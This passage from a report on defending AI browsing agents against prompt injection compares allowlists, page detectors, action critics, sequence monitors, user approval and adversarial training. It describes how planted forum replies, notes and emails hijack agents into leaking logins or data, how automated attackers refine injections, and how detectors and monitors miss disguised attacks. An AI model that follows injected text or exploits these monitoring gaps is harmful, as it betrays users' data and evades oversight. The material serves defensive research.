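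The four systems put the decision in different places:

| System | What it restricts | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Origin Sets | Origins | A model that sees no untrusted web content |
| Claude in Chrome | Navigations and other consequential actions | Mostly the user |
| ceLLMate | Web requests | A model chooses from prepared policies, and the user confirms |
| Prismata | Parts of a page | Models that see only the task or a small part of the page |

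### What restriction costs

Supporters of strict limits don't trust a model to restrict itself. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that ordinary code should enforce safety rules, and that an agent that copies customer records into Salesforce should be able to reach only Salesforce and the system that holds the records. Zenity's Michael Bargury told the Black Hat audience that a capable model will get around instructions about what not to do, so developers should build hard boundaries into code. Meng and colleagues add that attackers have repeatedly beaten defences that depend on a model by adapting to them.

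The best evidence for this view is how much a model's resistance varies with the attacker, as it did in Anthropic's coding tests. More persuasive text wouldn't make a browser open a site that is missing from a fixed list of allowed sites. Lan and colleagues found that an allowlist blocked every request to clearly external attacker servers, even though their small model was easy to hijack.

Not every system that restricts sites offers this certainty. Chrome's gate and ceLLMate's policy selection both rely on models. Those models are harder to attack because they don't read untrusted pages in full, but they can still approve the wrong site. A fixed list doesn't use a model, but it is the least useful option for open-ended tasks.

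Critics say that an agent confined to a list of sites can't do much of what makes browsing agents useful. A session allowlist can work for comparison shopping when the user wants prices from three particular shops, but not when the agent has to find the shops. The unsigned guide therefore goes too far in saying that general research and comparison shopping can't use one at all. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that the safer browsers in their tests gave their agents much less to work with, which they say severely limits what those agents can do.

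Few published measurements show how often restrictions stop an agent from finishing legitimate tasks. Prismata lowered one agent's success rate on ordinary tasks, with no attack present, from 29.9% to 26.6%, a loss of about one in nine of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. That agent failed most tasks even without Prismata, and the figure measures the effect of restrictions within pages, not between sites. In the ceLLMate evaluation, a model selected the right policies at least 94% of the time for every type of site, but the researchers did not measure how many tasks an agent then finished. Neither Parker nor Berschadski says how often Chrome's gate refuses a site that the task needed.

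Wrong refusals add up over a long task. If a gate wrongly refused 2% of the new sites an agent needs, and each mistake were independent, a task that needs ten new sites would have about an 18% chance of at least one wrong refusal. A missing price from one shop may not change the answer, but a refused payment page would ruin the task. Tasks that cover many sites would be affected most, and those are the tasks people have most reason to delegate.

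An allowlist barely limits a company agent that updates the same two systems every day, and it stops any chain that leaves those systems. For someone planning a trip across unfamiliar sites, an allowlist would block part of the search. They could still keep the agent out of their mailbox and bank account, which it doesn't need to compare hotel prices.

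## Checking each step with detectors, critics and user approval

A traveller whose agent searches unfamiliar hotel sites can't rely on a list of approved sites to keep hostile pages away. The browser can still check the agent's work during the chain. A detector can scan each page, a second model (a critic) can judge each action before the browser carries it out, and the user can approve the actions that matter most. Each check works with different information:

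| Check | What it has to go on | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Page detector | The content of one page | Earlier pages, and who wrote the text |
| Action critic | The user's goal and a description of the next action | The page that prompted the action |
| User approval | Whatever the prompt displays | Usually the earlier steps and the pages behind them |

### Scanning each page

Perplexity, the maker of Comet, has published a detector called BrowseSafe and the pages used to train and test it. In *BrowseSafe*, Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) built 14,719 artificial pages modelled on what a real browsing agent had read, and kept 3,680 for testing. Some contain an injection in either hidden code or visible text. Both hostile and harmless pages contain innocent features that resemble attacks, such as hidden form fields, so a detector can't succeed just by looking for those.

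BrowseSafe scans a page in under a second, while the agent's main model plans the next action. BrowseSafe splits a long page into chunks and blocks the whole page if any chunk looks hostile. The agent then receives a block notice from the browser instead of the page's text, and can try another route.

In the test, BrowseSafe caught 84.1% of hostile pages. The team chose a setting meant to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless pages, though the published scores imply a rate of about 1.7%. Of the pages BrowseSafe flagged, 97.8% were hostile, but that share was so high only because hostile pages were common in the test. If one page in 1,000 were hostile, a detector with the same detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would be right in only about 8% of its alarms.

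A larger dataset suggests that most alarms in real use are indeed false. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with about 1.15 million pages that a deployed browsing agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The agent's own classifier had flagged about 603,000 of them, and a search for suspicious phrases supplied the rest. After the team removed duplicates, three other models voted on each remaining page and confirmed an injection on 58,036. Even if the classifier had flagged all of these, the models confirmed only about one in ten of its alarms.

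Those 58,036 pages are also better evidence than Google's crawl that agents meet injections in ordinary use, because an agent had opened every one. But they don't show how many injections worked or would have done serious harm, and some may come from researchers testing the browser.

Detectors do worse when the attacker avoids obvious commands. Zhang and colleagues found that the average accuracy of more than 20 models, with hostile and harmless pages weighted equally, fell from 84.9% for explicit instructions to 74.6% for text disguised as ordinary content. BrowseSafe also did much worse when the attacker hid text in kinds of places that weren't in its training data, and it doesn't check images. *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the security company Lasso got 36% of its attempts past BrowseSafe within hours.

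OpenAI argues that such classifiers usually miss fully developed attacks that work like social engineering, because spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. In one example, an email posing as a follow-up about a company restructuring worked against ChatGPT 50% of the time in tests with one user request. The forum reply in the dishwasher example is even harder to detect, because it only says that a certain partner handles warranty repairs, and a detector would have to know that this is false.

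A separate detector can catch injections that the agent's own model would follow. Chen and colleagues asked 15 models to classify pages and, in a separate run, to carry out a task on them. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had detected that injection when asked to look for one.

### False alarms over a whole task

A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% per page would interrupt about 18% of 20-page tasks and 63% of 100-page tasks. Many detectors have higher rates. The table includes BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector that Chen and colleagues trained on their own dataset, and two general models that they prompted to look for injections. The last column is calculated as if alarms on different pages were independent.

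| Detector and page format | Hostile pages missed | Harmless pages flagged | 20-page tasks with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe, page code | 16% | 1.7% | 29% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, page code | 2% | 1.35% | 24% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, simplified text | 6% | 7.40% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, page code | About 20% | 4.03% | 56% |
| GPT-6 Astra, page code | 3% | 14.32% | 95% |

BrowseSafe's results come from an older test, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. BrowseSafe-Guard had the advantage of training on pages from the same collection. The harmless pages in the newer test were copies of hostile pages with the injection removed, which may be harder to classify than ordinary pages. False alarms probably also cluster on certain sites, which would mean that fewer tasks have a false alarm than the table suggests.

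How much a false alarm disrupts a task depends on what the browser does next. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a system that handles alarms efficiently could accept a false-alarm rate of 5% or even 10% in order to catch more attacks. At those rates, 64% or 88% of 20-page tasks would have at least one false alarm. That may be acceptable if the agent can use another page, but not if the browser stops to ask the user every time.

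### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Chrome's critic, described by Parker, checks each action after the planner proposes it. The critic receives a description of the action but no unfiltered page content, and decides whether the action serves the user's goal. If it vetoes the action, it gives the planner feedback for proposing another. After repeated failures, the planner can hand control back to the user.

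An attacker can't use text on a page to instruct the critic directly, which is an advantage over asking the planner to check itself. The attacker may still influence the description, for example by choosing a reassuring domain name. Parker doesn't report how many attacks the critic stops or how often it vetoes legitimate actions.

The critic should be good at catching actions that clearly don't suit the task, such as opening Gmail to summarise a Reddit post. The dishwasher chain is much harder to catch, because each hop suits the task and a critic could reasonably approve it.

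The critic is most likely to catch the attack at the booking form, when the agent is about to type the manufacturer's login into a site on another domain. A fixed rule could catch this more reliably, just as password managers refuse to fill in a saved login on the wrong site. Chrome's agent has no direct access to saved passwords, but in this example the user put the login in the request. If the form asked only for a name, an address and a preferred date, the action would look normal.

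The sign of the attack is that the repair site's address came from a stranger's reply. The critic doesn't read the page, so it has this information only if the browser supplies it. A label such as "link from a user's comment" might be enough, and would identify the link's source without exposing the critic to the comment itself.

### Judging the whole sequence

Some sequences of actions are harmful even though every step is permitted. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. When the agent later asks to send report.csv to the auditor, the file name and the recipient both look fine.

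Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which data went into each file and checks the next action against the user's original restriction. It caught 86% of violations that depended on earlier steps. Without this record, it caught only 20%, which is good evidence that checking each action in isolation would miss most such violations. When the monitor could block actions, one agent caused harm in 6 of 120 attacked runs instead of 52. The agent completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks, down from 104.

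These tests used small models and complete records of what the agent did with files and messages. When the records had gaps, the monitor caught only 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps. Complete records would be harder to keep in a browser, because much of the data passes through the agent's history instead of a file. Remembering earlier steps also wouldn't be enough in the dishwasher example, because the booking broke no restriction the user had set.

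Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses a judge that sees more than one step. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the judge sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the content it has read. This keeps planted text and the agent's own justifications from persuading the judge.

The judge wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. If mistakes were independent, an agent taking 100 actions would have about a 33% chance of at least one wrong block, though most wrong blocks require only a retry. The judge missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%. The judge also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data.

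Showing the judge the agent's explanations and the content the agent had read made the judge worse at detecting when the agent had gone too far. But Anthropic notes that without that content, the judge can't distinguish details the agent found in search results from ones it invented. It also couldn't detect that the repair site's address came from a forum reply.

General-purpose models that receive the full history often intervene at the wrong time. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,139 simulated sequences that each led to harm. On average, the models stopped the agent too early, before the first sign of danger, in 46.6% of sequences. The best model, GPT-4o, stopped it at the right time and correctly identified the danger in 40.74%. The sequences came from areas such as cooking, laboratory work and digital tools, and most of the models were old by 2026, so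 these rates are only a rough guide to performance in browsing.

Ready-made safety classifiers did worse in *ASEval* (2026). Qwen3Guard caught between 3.3% and 17.8% of harmful runs, and Llama Guard 3 never caught more than 5.6%. *BraveGuard* (2026) describes retraining models from the same two families on complete records of agents' work, because the safety of an action can depend on what happens before and after it. However, a live monitor has no record of what happens after the action it is checking.

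### Which hops need the user's approval

Chrome requires the user's confirmation before the agent signs in with a saved password. According to Parker, the agent also tries to pause before a purchase, a payment or a message, and either gets permission or lets the user complete the step.

Most hops don't need approval, because opening another public page usually does little harm. Asking the user is more useful before the agent opens a site where the user is signed in, or before it moves private data from one site to another, which is when SOPGuard asks. In the Comet attack, a prompt before the agent opened Gmail would have given the user an obvious reason to refuse.

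The browser can ask the user to approve each site or each address. A task with 20 pages on five sites would need five approvals by site or 20 by address. Most people can judge whether summarising a Reddit post requires Gmail, but few will read a long address closely enough to notice private data in it. It makes more sense to ask the user about sites and have software check the addresses, as OpenAI does with its index.

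Permission for a site covers everything the agent might do there, including things the user didn't expect when granting it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a survey in which Michael and Roesner found that permission given in advance may not suit a later situation. Purchases and messages should therefore still need separate approval.

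### Whether users read the prompts

The best measurements of approval come from coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this doesn't prove that users aren't reading the prompts. But users reject 39% of Claude's plans, so they seem to pay more attention when the question is broader. They may also reject a plan just because they would prefer a different approach.

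Anthropic had a research company give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, while Anthropic's automated judge blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts. Even so, a refusal rate of 13.6% is so low that user approval is probably a weak defence for anyone who sees many prompts. In October 2026, Anthropic said it would make automated review the default in most Claude apps for Pro, Max and Team subscribers.

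Better approval prompts help users reject unsafe requests. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, they approved 55% of the unsafe requests. A full log of earlier steps reduced this to 32.5%, and a plain statement of the action's consequences reduced it to 24.2%. The study was too small to establish that the statement worked better than the log. Volunteers who saw the statement took about twice as long as those with an ordinary prompt, and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests (86%, compared with 92%).

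Half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, whereas someone using a browsing agent might approve hundreds of harmless actions before encountering an attack. Many people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt hadn't made the consequences clear.

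*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents look for another way forward after a user denies permission. If planted text is still in its history, the agent may make the same request again in a different form.

### Training against an automated attacker

OpenAI also tries to make the agent itself harder to fool. OpenAI trained its automated attacker against Atlas by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success:

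1. The attacker writes a possible injection and sends it to a simulator.
2. The simulator runs the agent on it and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker revises the text and repeats the process several times before choosing a final version.
4. OpenAI trains the agent against the successful attacks, giving priority to those it currently fails to resist.

Reinforcement learning suits attacks with many steps because the attacker can learn from the final result even if no single step earns a reward. OpenAI also uses the records to improve its monitoring and other safeguards. As a result, it gave Atlas users a newly trained agent, but it didn't say how much this reduced successful attacks. Google also runs automated attacks on Chrome's agent, focusing on social media posts, advertisements and attacks that could cause lasting harm.

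Chen and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains from this kind of feedback. They gave an automated attacker up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks. The original injections from real pages succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks, depending on the agent. After the attacker revised them, the injections succeeded on 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and at least 79% against each of the other five agents. When the attacker had to change something in the agent's environment instead of only its answer, the rates fell to 7.9% for Sonnet 5 and 28.5% for GPT-5.5.

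These results support OpenAI's decision to train against an adaptive attacker. They also show how much an outsider could gain from repeated access to the same agent. OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and says it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### Gartner's advice and the case for layers

In December 2025, the research firm Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers until they could adequately manage the risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists prompt injection among Gartner's reasons, along with stolen logins, mistaken purchases and employees who might use the browser to complete their security training. Better injection defences would therefore address only some of Gartner's concerns.

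Browser makers accept that each defence will sometimes fail and argue for using several together. Parker says Chrome's combination of fixed rules and models should make attacks difficult and costly. Some evidence supports this approach. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had full access and 5.83% of the time when an automated reviewer checked its actions. It is hard to tell from the same test how much Anthropic's own reviewer adds, because only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded without extra safeguards.

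Adding layers helps less when they miss the same attacks. If a page detector missed 16% of attacks and an action judge independently missed 17%, only about 2.7% would get past both. If the judge missed every attack that the detector missed, 16% would get past both. Anthropic argues that its judge is harder to fool because the judge never sees the text that misled the agent. That should help against a planted command to send out a password. It helps less against the forum reply in the dishwasher example, which looks like ordinary advice to the detector and leads to a booking that looks reasonable to the judge.
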